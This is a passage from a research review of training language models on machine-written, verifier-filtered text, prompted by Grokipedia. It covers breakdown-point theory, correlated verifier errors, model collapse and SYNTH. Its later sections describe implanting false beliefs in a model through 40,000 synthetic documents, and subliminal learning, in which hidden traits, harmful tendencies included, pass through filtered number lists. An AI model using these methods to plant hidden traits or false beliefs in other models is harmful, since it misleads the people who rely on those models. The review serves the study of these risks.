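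The restart ended the stoppage, but it did not restore the old decisions in the log, and Grok still reviews articles it wrote. These faults need different repairs. A reviewer with its own evidence might have caught the false story about Savage, but it could not have helped in June if suggestions were not reaching it. Staff who watched the queue could have restarted it or posted a notice, but that would not have made Grok's decisions more accurate. Keeping every decision in the log as first recorded would let outsiders measure how often Grok is wrong, though it would not correct any articles.

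Early observations suggest that Grok began with the best-known subjects. The blogger Camestros Felapton (2026), in *Slopopedia lurches back*, found that the site now included several recent deaths and Andy Burnham's move from mayor of Greater Manchester to prime minister, but that less notable pages still had many errors. A month later, Adair described the articles as often out of date. Neither took a systematic sample. A better test would be to check a random sample of the 13,002 stalled suggestions to see how many Grok has now decided, and how many of those correctly.

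The average political slant of Grokipedia's biographies of politicians barely changed between February and November 8, although Grokipedia rewrote articles in March and later paused and restarted editing. Koch and Posztos downloaded the same biographies on both dates. Republicans' biographies were on average 0.126 further right than Wikipedia's in February and 0.125 in November, while Democrats' were about level with Wikipedia's both times. Individual articles may still have improved or got worse.

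## Theory of training on checked machine-written text

Grok accepted or rejected its own suggested changes to Grokipedia. Developers filter machine-written training data in much the same way, using a verifier to choose which items to keep. Since 2024, several research groups have worked out mathematically what happens to a model trained on the items the verifier keeps.

### The breakdown point

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, imagine a model that labels a large number of items and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A verifier keeps each correct item with probability φ and each wrong item with probability ψ. A new model then trains on whatever is left. Under the theorem's assumptions, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below

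breakdown point = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if *p* is above it.

The formula is a majority rule. Of the original items, the verifier keeps a fraction (1 − *p*)φ that are correct and a fraction *p*ψ that are wrong. The correct ones outnumber the wrong ones exactly when *p* is below the breakdown point. When there are only two possible labels, a model trained on a mostly wrong set learns to swap them.

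Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are wrong, so *p* is 0.10.

| | No verifier | Verifier that catches 70% of errors | Verifier that shares the writer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ψ | 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Correct claims kept | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong claims kept | 100 | 30 | 95 |
| Share of kept claims that are wrong | 10% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Breakdown point | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.5 |

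The verifier that shares the writer's mistakes rejects 50 claims, but 45 of them were correct, and the remaining text is no more accurate than before. A developer who sees only the number of rejections could easily think the verifier is working.

Developers also need to measure ψ on the kind of mistake their text contains. For the citation checker described earlier, ψ was 0.10 in an artificial test but 0.63 on claims that people had labeled as unsupported. If *p* is 0.10 and φ is 0.95, that difference raises the share of wrong items in the kept text from 1.2% to 6.9%.

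### Why a wrong date may have nothing to outvote it

The theorem assumes two equally common labels, a simple rule that separates them, and an unlimited supply of data. It also assumes that the verifier judges each item independently. El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, analyzed a mixture of real and filtered data without assuming an unlimited supply, and found that accuracy changed gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. In Feng and colleagues' own simulations with limited data, a weak verifier gave better results with about 10,000 items than with more.

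The assumption that there is one rule to learn is a bigger problem for encyclopedias. Suppose the items are photographs labeled "steel bridge" or "stone bridge", and 3.4% of the labels are wrong. The other 96.6% still show what steel looks like, so the new model can learn to classify even the mislabeled photographs correctly. But a model can't learn when the Harrow Bridge opened from the correct dates of other bridges. If the only sentence about it that passes the verifier wrongly gives 1887, the model has no correct examples to outweigh the error.

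For isolated facts, then, the share of kept claims that are wrong is a better guide than the breakdown point. In the example, a model that learned every kept claim would learn 30 false ones, even though the error rate of 10% is far below the breakdown point of 76%.

Repeating a fact in training data helps a model learn it only if the mistakes about it differ from one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59%, while smaller models showed no preference. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the correct solution got about 50%,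 even in models with 3 billion parameters.

Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs after consistently changing names, for example by replacing every "France" with "Japan". The models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, about the same as guessing. On the mathematical problems, when consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the models preferred the incorrect solution in 90% of pairs.

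These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and they slightly favored the truth over one kind of consistent error. The experiments still give reason to worry about copied mistakes, which are consistent and can easily outnumber a single correct source.

### Choosing among a model's answers

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model's output contains good answers that the model can't pick out itself. They trained a small model on 200,000 worked examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. An answer counted as correct if its total error was within 1%. The model's single best guess was correct 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, so a verifier with access to the correct answers could have tripled its accuracy. The candidate to which the model assigned the highest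 probability was correct only 19.2% of the time.

The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million machine-generated answers. Without a verifier, the new models were less accurate than the one that had produced the answers. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The imperfect verifiers they tested also helped, though they kept some wrong answers along with every correct one. With these, the new models became more accurate than the original once the breakdown point reached about 0.65, which a verifier can reach while letting through about half of the wrong answers.

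Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the original model's error rate, as the theory predicts. But a model that is right 20.2% of the time has an error rate of about 80%, so the match is loose. One likely reason is that a calculation can go wrong in many ways, whereas with two labels only one wrong answer is possible. Scattered errors don't consistently train the new model toward the same wrong answer, so they do less harm than the theorem allows for.

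Training on selected answers didn't help every model. One model that already scored 93% under a looser 2% standard scored at most 87.3% after further training on a million answers from the weaker model.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the language model Llama-2 to summarize news on an eighth of a collection of articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarize every article in the collection. They compared three ways of choosing which machine summaries to train on. The first kept those that shared the most words with the human summaries. The other two kept those that were most predictable to a model, either Llama-2 itself or Llama-3, which wrote better summaries.

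Selecting machine summaries by comparing them with the human ones worked best. An eighth of the machine summaries, chosen this way, trained a better model than all the human ones did. A stronger model is not always a better selector. Llama-3 is stronger than Llama-2, but its choices were about as good as a random selection, while Llama-2's own choices produced a model better than the original.

Llama-2's success may not show that a writer can check itself because, as Feng and colleagues point out, most of the news articles gave the model information it hadn't been trained on. This is closer to grounded writing, as in SYNTH, than to writing from memory, as in LLMpedia. The experiment is also weak evidence about fact-checking, because neither model checked any facts, and a summary with the wrong year can share almost all its words with the correct one.

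### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

A verifier's ψ depends on which model's mistakes it is checking. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test in which models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which of six models had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how believable each model's errors were.

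Better writers can also make errors harder for a verifier to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) pairs 15 verifiers with 15 writers. Weaker writers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect, while stronger writers tended to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution. Suppose a better writer cuts *p* from 0.10 to 0.05, but its subtler mistakes raise ψ from 0.30 to 0.60. If φ stays at 0.95, the share of wrong claims in the kept text falls only from 3.4% to 3.2%.

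An obvious remedy is to add a second verifier and keep only the claims that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that will get past both:

share accepted by both = ψ₁ψ₂ + ρ√(ψ₁(1 − ψ₁)ψ₂(1 − ψ₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two verifiers' errors. If each verifier accepts 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, 9% of false claims will pass both. If they make exactly the same errors, 30% will pass both and the second verifier adds nothing. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' yes-or-no answers. At that correlation, about 14% would pass both.

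Using models from different developers helped surprisingly little in a test of 15 models from five families, which used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Models from different families made less correlated errors, but each verifier's accuracy mattered more.

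Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They gave two models a claim and its opposite. If both models accepted both statements, each had made a mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. It can't catch mistakes that the models make consistently. If two models have both wrongly learned that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1887, they will accept the claim that it opened after 1880 and reject the claim that it opened before then.

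Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so this problem may not go away as models improve.

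### Whether a model can check a fact it can't produce

Feng and colleagues start from the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is often true of calculations and computer programs, because a verifier can work through the steps or run the code. But a verifier can't check a date, such as the year the Harrow Bridge opened, by reasoning alone if it has never come across that date.

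In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could recall it, and they retained recognition better than recall during later training on other subjects. A model can therefore be a useful verifier of its own writing about facts it has seen often enough to recognize but not often enough to recall.

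Commercial models followed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They did best on widely published stock prices and less well on basketball scores. On winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage, they never became reliable at both producing and checking the answers. Obscure articles probably contain many facts like these, which a model can neither write correctly nor check from memory.

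Davidson and colleagues also changed the invented facts and continued training. The models switched to the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct. A model that first learned 1887 and was later corrected to 1878 might write 1878 in its own article but approve someone else's article with 1887.

To remove a mistake, a verifier needs information that the writer lacked or didn't use. This could be the county history for the Harrow Bridge, and for one of the invented accusations against Savage it was a press release with the date of the plea. A different model trained on the same data may not have this information, but the model that wrote the text has it when given the right document.

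### Repeated rounds and the verifier's beliefs

A developer may repeat the process by having the newly trained model write the next batch of text. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this repetition when the verifier is partly wrong. They object that Feng and colleagues treated mistakes as random wrong labels, whereas a model's real errors come from what it has failed to learn.

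They used linear regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. Suppose a model estimates how much steel a certain kind of bridge needs. The true figure is 10 tonnes per meter, but the verifier believes it is 11. For a bridge 100 meters long, the verifier therefore expects 1,100 tonnes, and it accepts any answer close enough to that. In symbols, it accepts a weight *y* for a bridge of length *x* if

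|*y* − 11*x*| ≤ *rx* + *c*

where *r* sets how strict the verifier is and *c* allows for ordinary variation. With *r* = 2 and *c* = 50, it accepts anything from 850 to 1,350 tonnes. It never reveals its own estimate, only whether it accepts an answer.

Filtering removes extreme answers, so the next model's estimate depends less on chance variation in the original data (lower variance). It also pulls the estimate toward 11 (higher bias). One round improves the model if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias and the verifier keeps enough answers, which can happen even if the verifier is somewhat wrong.

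The verifier's bias matters more with each round. Yi and colleagues proved that the model's expected distance from the verifier's belief shrinks toward zero, provided the number of accepted answers keeps growing. The table shows a hypothetical case in which each round halves the distance and there is no random variation.

| Round | Poor first model | Fairly good first model | Very good first model |
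|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.0 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Eventually | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The poor model improves throughout but never reaches the true figure of 10. The fairly good one almost reaches it after two rounds, then moves away. The very good one gets worse from the start because it was already more accurate than the verifier. A stricter verifier would only bring all three models to 11 sooner.

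Yi and colleagues saw similar early gains when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the output. The generator improved quickly and then leveled off at a score of 21.2 (lower is better). A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.6. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the gains stopped earlier or reversed.

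A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds before leveling off. Each verifier had a lot of information that the model it checked lacked, either thousands of extra images or the human-written summaries. A developer checking new encyclopedia articles won't have a correct version of each one to compare it with. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof assumes a single true answer for the model to approach, which may not exist for language in general.

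Even so, the result describes a known danger in reference works. The administrators of Croatian Wikipedia acted as strongly biased verifiers, and the articles came to match their beliefs. If Musk's plan to rewrite the training data relied on Grok alone to approve changes, the retrained model would tend toward Grok's existing answers. Outside sources could prevent this, but the process would then inherit any bias in how they were chosen.

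### When stricter checking doesn't help

A verifier that is never wrong can still cause problems by changing which questions remain in the data. Sheen and Zhou (2026) also used linear regression in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, but their verifier has access to the truth and accepts any answer within a fixed distance of it. They found that a stricter limit doesn't always reduce the new model's error.

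Suppose bridges need 10 tonnes of steel per meter, but a model estimates 14. The verifier uses the correct figure and accepts any total that is off by no more than 50 tonnes. It rejects the model's answer of 1,400 tonnes for a 100-meter bridge, which is 400 tonnes too high, but accepts 140 tonnes for a 10-meter bridge, which is only 40 tonnes too high. If the model always applies its estimate exactly, the verifier will accept only answers for bridges up to 12.5 meters long. Those answers all still imply 14 tonnes per meter, so a new model trained on them will not learn the correct figure.

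Adding some randomness to the answers can help, because the model will then occasionally give a figure near 1,000 tonnes for the 100-meter bridge, and the verifier will keep it. A moderate amount works best, since too much wastes most of the answers or adds noise.

With enough randomness and enough accepted answers, repeated strict checking removes the original model's mistakes. Sheen and Zhou proved that each round multiplies the contribution of the initial squared error by at most a constant less than one. Halving the checker's limit while keeping the randomness the same makes that constant 16 times smaller. Some error from random sampling remains, however many rounds the developer runs.

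A strict verifier can also make a model worse when developers update only some of its parameters, a common practice because it takes less compute. The fixed parameters keep their errors, and the verifier leaves less data to train the others. Sheen and Zhou tested this on real data by training a model to predict people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, and an intermediate level of strictness gave the best results. The test isn't clean evidence about perfect verifiers, because people's ratings also vary.

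Yi and colleagues fixed the mix of questions in each round, so they didn't find this effect. Filtering an encyclopedia would change its mix of subjects considerably. A verifier that kept only the LLMpedia claims that Wikipedia supports would remove about 15% of those about subjects two links from Vannevar Bush and 44% of those about subjects six links away. The remaining text would probably be more accurate, but the next model would learn least from it about the obscure subjects where the first one was weakest. A verifier with the county history could avoid some of this loss by changing 1887 to 1878 instead of discarding the sentence, but none of these accept-or-reject theories includes that option.

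## Training experiments on machine-written text

Proofs about filtered data rely on simplified models, so researchers have also trained real language models on machine-written text. The best-known early experiments tested an extreme case, in which each model learned only from the previous model's output.

### Model collapse and the original data

In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They had it write a dataset to replace that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well and sometimes wrote nonsense. The ninth-generation model, given the start of a passage on medieval church building, listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a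 tenth of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

Rare facts are lost partly by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 passages, and a model writes 10,000 new passages, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, and the next model, if trained only on those passages, cannot learn the fact.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to the old instead of replacing it. They compared the two policies in linear regression. If limited data gives the first model an error of *e*, then after *n* generations the error is

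replacing the data: *n* × *e*

accumulating the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *e*

After ten generations, the error is 10*e* if each generation's data replaces the earlier data and 1.55*e* if it is added to the earlier data. When data accumulates this way, the error never exceeds about 1.65*e*. In experiments on models of various sizes and designs, keeping the original data also prevented collapse.

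Collapse is therefore a smaller worry for a developer who trains on Wikipedia alongside a machine-written encyclopedia. But the bound applies to average error, which can be low even when many facts are wrong. If one old article correctly dates the Harrow Bridge to 1878 and five generations of machine-written articles date it to 1887, the model will probably learn the wrong year even though the developer kept all the original data.

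### How Pleias made and tested SYNTH

The most thorough public test of grounded machine-written text used SYNTH, a dataset that Pleias built and tested itself. *It's All Training* describes how models turned a Wikipedia passage into training items.

Pleias first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write examples of the items it wanted, then used them to train two smaller helper models. One helper read a passage and wrote a question about it. Software picked the question's type, difficulty, language and style, as well as the kind of person asking, because earlier datasets that relied on one template, such as the textbook chapter, had become repetitive. In 20% of cases, the software specified a question that was absurd, ambiguous or based on a false premise, so that the right response was to refuse, correct the user or hedge.

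The other helper received the question, the passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. It wrote out its reasoning in a shorthand that marks individual claims as certain or uncertain, then wrote an answer. Pleias criticizes other synthetic datasets for lacking a step that verifies facts, but its account of SYNTH doesn't include one either. Having the right passage should prevent the helper from inventing many facts, but the paper doesn't report how often the answers match their passages.

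Coverage was also uneven, with the 10,000 most important articles contributing all their sections and the next 40,000 only their introductions. In Walden and colleagues' audit of biographies, introductions often contained unsupported claims.

Pleias trained four models on SYNTH alone, with 56 million, 321 million, 594 million and 13.2 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters (here about a billion) for each token. To measure factual precision, the researchers asked each model about 500 subjects drawn from the seed articles. Another model checked each claim in the answers against the subject's Wikipedia article.

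| Model | Training tokens | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 594 million | 158 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
| SYNTH, mixture of experts | 50 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% |
| OLMoE | 5.1 trillion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 2 trillion | 36.9% | 7.6% | 55.5% | 82.9% |

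The SYNTH models had the highest true rates, after far less training than the other models, which were trained mostly on web text. The paper also reports that they had the highest precision at every size, but in its table the largest SYNTH model is slightly behind OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, by gaps small enough to be chance. That model's false rate was clearly higher than theirs, so it made more checkable claims and got more of them wrong.

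The test also favored SYNTH, because every subject came from an article whose content the SYNTH models had been trained on about a hundred times. So Pleias repeated it with 600 Wikipedia articles that weren't among the seeds. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, up from 20% for seed subjects, and the precision of its answers fell to 62%. OLMoE declined 7% of the time and kept a precision of 81%. In the answers they attempted, OLMoE made about four times as many false statements as the SYNTH model but eleven times as many true ones.

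Declining two-thirds of the time is good behavior for a model that hasn't read about a subject. The training items with refusals probably helped, but Pleias didn't report a version trained without them, so their effect is uncertain. The markers of certainty were a weaker signal. The largest model's true rate averaged 50% when its reasoning contained mostly confident markers and 41% when it contained mostly uncertain ones. The smallest model's rate was 17% in both cases.

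For a cleaner comparison, Pleias trained two more models with the same design as the 594-million-parameter one. It trained one on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents, then briefly trained both to answer questions. On open-ended questions, the SYNTH model scored 24.3%, the PDF model 13.5% and the Wikipedia model 10.2%. On 22 multiple-choice tests, the SYNTH model scored 42.2% and the other two scored 25.1% and 26.1%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options.

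The result is good evidence that a small model can learn more usable knowledge from exercises based on part of Wikipedia than from the articles themselves, but it is weaker evidence about truthfulness. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, so the model trained on it had far more practice with the format of the tests, and it learned indirectly from Gemini as well as from Wikipedia. The researchers also didn't report factual precision for the two comparison models, so the result doesn't directly show whether training on machine-written exercises leads to fewer false statements than training on the human-written originals.

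### When facts from Wikipedia do worse

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) did make that comparison, and the models trained on human-chosen facts did worse. Finetuning means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. The researchers finetuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Some versions learned from facts in Wikipedia, and others from facts that the model had produced itself.

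The researchers split all the text into claims, filtered them, and had a model join the remaining claims into new passages. For the external filter, a program kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. For the internal filter, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to keep the claims that the model seemed to represent as true. A third version kept claims at random. Shorter answers tend to be more accurate, so every version of a passage had the same number of claims. The table gives the share of correct claims in biographies of people who weren't in the finetuning data.

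| Facts used for finetuning | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia's | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia's, if the model seemed to believe them | 66.9% | 42.6% | No claims passed |
| The model's own, at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| The model's own, if Wikipedia supported them | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| The model's own, if it seemed to believe them | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

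Filtered facts from the model itself gave better results than Wikipedia's facts for all three models and all three kinds of text. Even a random selection of the model's claims, including false ones, beat Wikipedia's facts in six of the nine cases. The internal filter did best in all nine, though in one of them by only a tenth of a point.

The researchers think this happened because Wikipedia's facts were often new to the model. A model trained to write "born in Leeds in 1931" about someone its earlier training didn't cover may learn to supply a birthplace and a year for everyone. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with invented people, some of whom were covered in a model's earlier training. Finetuning the model on one kind of fact, such as universities, entirely about unfamiliar people cut its accuracy on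 the same kind of fact about familiar people by more than half. It also got worse at questions about real people and places. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training undid much of the damage.

The models in the factuality experiment also became more accurate partly by writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from an average of 63 claims to about 10, and it declined 29% of requests, up from 1%. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average accuracy gives roughly 19 correct claims per biography before finetuning and 8 afterward. The random selections nearly doubled Mistral's accuracy without any filter for truth, which shows how much of the gain came from brevity.

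A model had reworded the "human-written" versions, so the experiment tests whether it matters who chose the facts. It can't show whether human prose is better or worse to train on.

Its result applies to the last stage of training, which aims to get a model to state what it already knows. Developers include encyclopedias in the main stage to teach the model things it doesn't know, and a model can't learn the opening date of an obscure bridge from its own guesses. The researchers acknowledge that their method wouldn't produce useful answers in a field the model knew nothing about.

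### Errors and omissions in generated text

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors a generator adds and whether its text still helps in the main stage of training. They found pairs of web documents on related subjects and trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write the second document of each pair given the first. They then used it to generate billions of tokens of new documents and trained a fresh model on the real and generated text together.

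An automated fact-checker found errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment, which started from 10 billion tokens of real text, and in 8.7% of those in the larger one, which started from 50 billion. It found errors in only 1.8% of real documents. That rate is suspiciously low for web text, so the checker probably missed many errors. The ratios are more informative than the rates themselves. In the smaller experiment, generated documents were about eight times as likely as real ones to contain an error the checker could detect, and in the larger one about five times as likely.

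One example started from a forum post about San Diego coffeehouses. Its author thought Caffe Calabria was by far the best and complained that Café Lestat's average baristas wasted good beans. The generated version was fluent and on topic, but it misrepresented the post by describing Café Lestat as the standout and its baristas as amazing.

The generated text still helped. In the smaller experiment, a model trained on the real documents repeated 20 times answered 47.7% of test questions correctly. Replacing some of that repetition with generated documents raised the score by 2.3 points, while training on 20 times as much real text raised it by 5.5 points. In the larger experiment, the gains were 0.8 and 1.7 points.

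These results suggest that a model can learn more from new text with some errors than from a fifteenth pass over the same correct text, but they don't show that the errors were harmless. Standard tests cover widely known facts, which many documents state correctly, so they wouldn't reveal whether the model now recommends Café Lestat. If generated and real documents were equally long, about 7% of the model's training text in the smaller experiment contained a detectable error, and nobody knows how many of those errors the model learned.

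A generator can also make a text worse without adding anything false. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the facts in Wikipedia articles when a model rewrites the articles. They used two standard rewriting methods, WRAP and Nemotron-CC, and their own, AFCS, which extracts a list of facts and then writes a passage around each one. A judge model decided whether a reader could recover each original fact exactly from the rewritten text, and human reviewers agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts.

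| | Before extra training | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts kept | – | 73.0% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| Facts kept, articles with 100 facts or more | – | 61.2% | 66.5% | 82.5% |
| Correct answers, subjects with 100 to 1,000 views a month | 11.6% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| Correct answers, subjects with over 10,000 views | 50.6% | 48.7% | 51.1% | 49.9% |

WRAP lost more than a quarter of the facts, and almost two-fifths in the densest articles. It often dropped people mentioned only in passing, single rows of tables, and exact dates. For example, it might rewrite "The Harrow Bridge opened on May 14, 1878" as "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1878." Every claim in the new passage is true, so the passage would get a perfect score in a claim-by-claim audit.

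For the lower half of the table, Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on another 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. All three kinds helped with obscure subjects, and AFCS helped most. The extra training made almost no difference for popular subjects, presumably because those facts had already appeared many times in the earlier training data.

Wang and colleagues were testing their own method. The facts they looked for have the same format as the ones AFCS extracts, which probably gives it an advantage in the first two rows. The scores on test questions don't have this weakness, though they can't show that better coverage was the only cause.

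The verifier in AFCS made little difference. It compared each extracted fact with the sentence it came from, and training without this step lowered scores by at most about 0.2 points. Human reviewers had judged 94% of the extracted facts correct, so there were few errors to remove, and the same model had both extracted and verified the facts. A verifier would have more errors to remove from an encyclopedia written from memory.

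### Teaching a model something false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training text consistently presents a falsehood as true. For each false fact, they described an imaginary world in which it was true, then had a language model write 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They finetuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

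They did this for 24 falsehoods of varying plausibility. These included the claims that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The model also applied the plausible falsehoods in related tasks. It used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and it accounted for the extra heat when estimating what bakeries spend on equipment. Warning the model that it had just learned something false and instructing it to reason from first principles reduced its belief only slightly. When another model pointed out contradictions in debates, the trained model often defended the falsehood with details from the invented documents. Telling a model the falsehood in its instructions, without any training, produced a much weaker belief, which the model often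 abandoned under questioning.

The model adopted blatant falsehoods less fully. It used the wrong law of gravity to solve physics problems, but recognized the law as wrong when asked to find the mistake in a text. This inconsistency is a reason to be careful with the word "belief". *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post that replicates some earlier results of this kind, argues that measurement is the main weakness of such research, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear beliefs that someone can look up.

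The findings suggest that models may easily learn errors about obscure facts. A wrong date for a minor bridge is plausible, and the training data probably contains nothing that contradicts it. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents produced much deeper beliefs than paraphrases of a single text, so SYNTH's varied exercises could entrench a mistake from Wikipedia.

The quantities are very different, however. In a similar experiment in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the documents averaged about 500 tokens. At that length, 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens about a single false fact. SYNTH produced roughly 100 items per passage, and only some of those would mention any given date. Slocum's team also gave the model its false documents at the end of training, so no later training could correct them.

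Anthropic already trains its Claude models this way, using machine-written documents that reflect the principles it wants them to follow, and reports that this helps reduce bad behavior in tests. The method can teach a model whatever the documents consistently support, so its safety depends on who writes and checks them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In all these experiments, the training text contained the information that the model learned. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that apparently learned something its training text didn't contain. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without that instruction, on the teacher's numbers. After training, the student named owls as its favorite animal more often than before.

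The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait. In a typical version, the filter keeps only numbers and commas, so the student trains only on lines such as "412, 533, 654". The journal Nature published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which reports that a teacher's harmful tendencies can pass to a student in the same way.

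Fact-checking could not catch the teacher's preference in these numbers, because they contain no factual claims. The preference slightly changes how often the teacher picks certain numbers, and the pattern shows up only across thousands of lines. A machine-written encyclopedia contains claims that can be checked, but writing one also involves many choices that are neither true nor false, such as which detail to mention first. Even a verifier that never made a mistake would let through any pattern in those choices, because it would accept every correct article.

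Later experiments found narrower limits to the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it in openly available models to a cheap method of finetuning. LoRA leaves a model's original table of parameters, *W*₀, unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as *W*₀, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. The rank *r*, which is the width of these tables, limits how complicated the correction can be.

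Nief and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for wolves and measured how often a student model named wolves in its answers. The rate was 8.9% before training. After training, it was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they updated all the parameters, as developers do in the main stage of training, the effect disappeared for every animal they tested. The effect also depended on the standard opening instruction used in the student's training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". When the test omitted that sentence, the rank-32 student named wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

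Subliminal learning may not be entirely an artifact. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and Nief's explanation may or may not apply there, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its finetuning service works. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original result but finds that its strength varies with the trait, the task and the model, and that some models don't show it at all. Tests may also miss some of the effect because, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student sometimes picks up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. A researcher who asks only about owls could overlook a new preference for another bird.

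For an encyclopedia, the relationship between the model that writes the articles and the model trained on them matters most. Nature Asia's summary notes that Cloud's main results come from teachers and students that were copies of the same model, and that the traits tested so far are simple. xAI would come close to these conditions if it finetuned Grok on articles that Grok had written. A different company that included Grokipedia in the main stage of training would be much further from them. The risk for that company looks low so far, though the evidence comes from lists of numbers and short finetuning runs.

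### From small experiments to a full training mix

Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the training mix for Olmo 3. In most of the experiments, the text being tested made up a far larger share.

| Experiment | Parameters | Share of training from the text under test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a model's own output | 125 million | 90% to 100% in later generations |
| SYNTH | 56 million to 13.2 billion | 100% |
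| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | 3 billion | 37.5% (smaller run), 12.5% (larger run) |
| Implanted false facts | 70 billion | Half of the documents |
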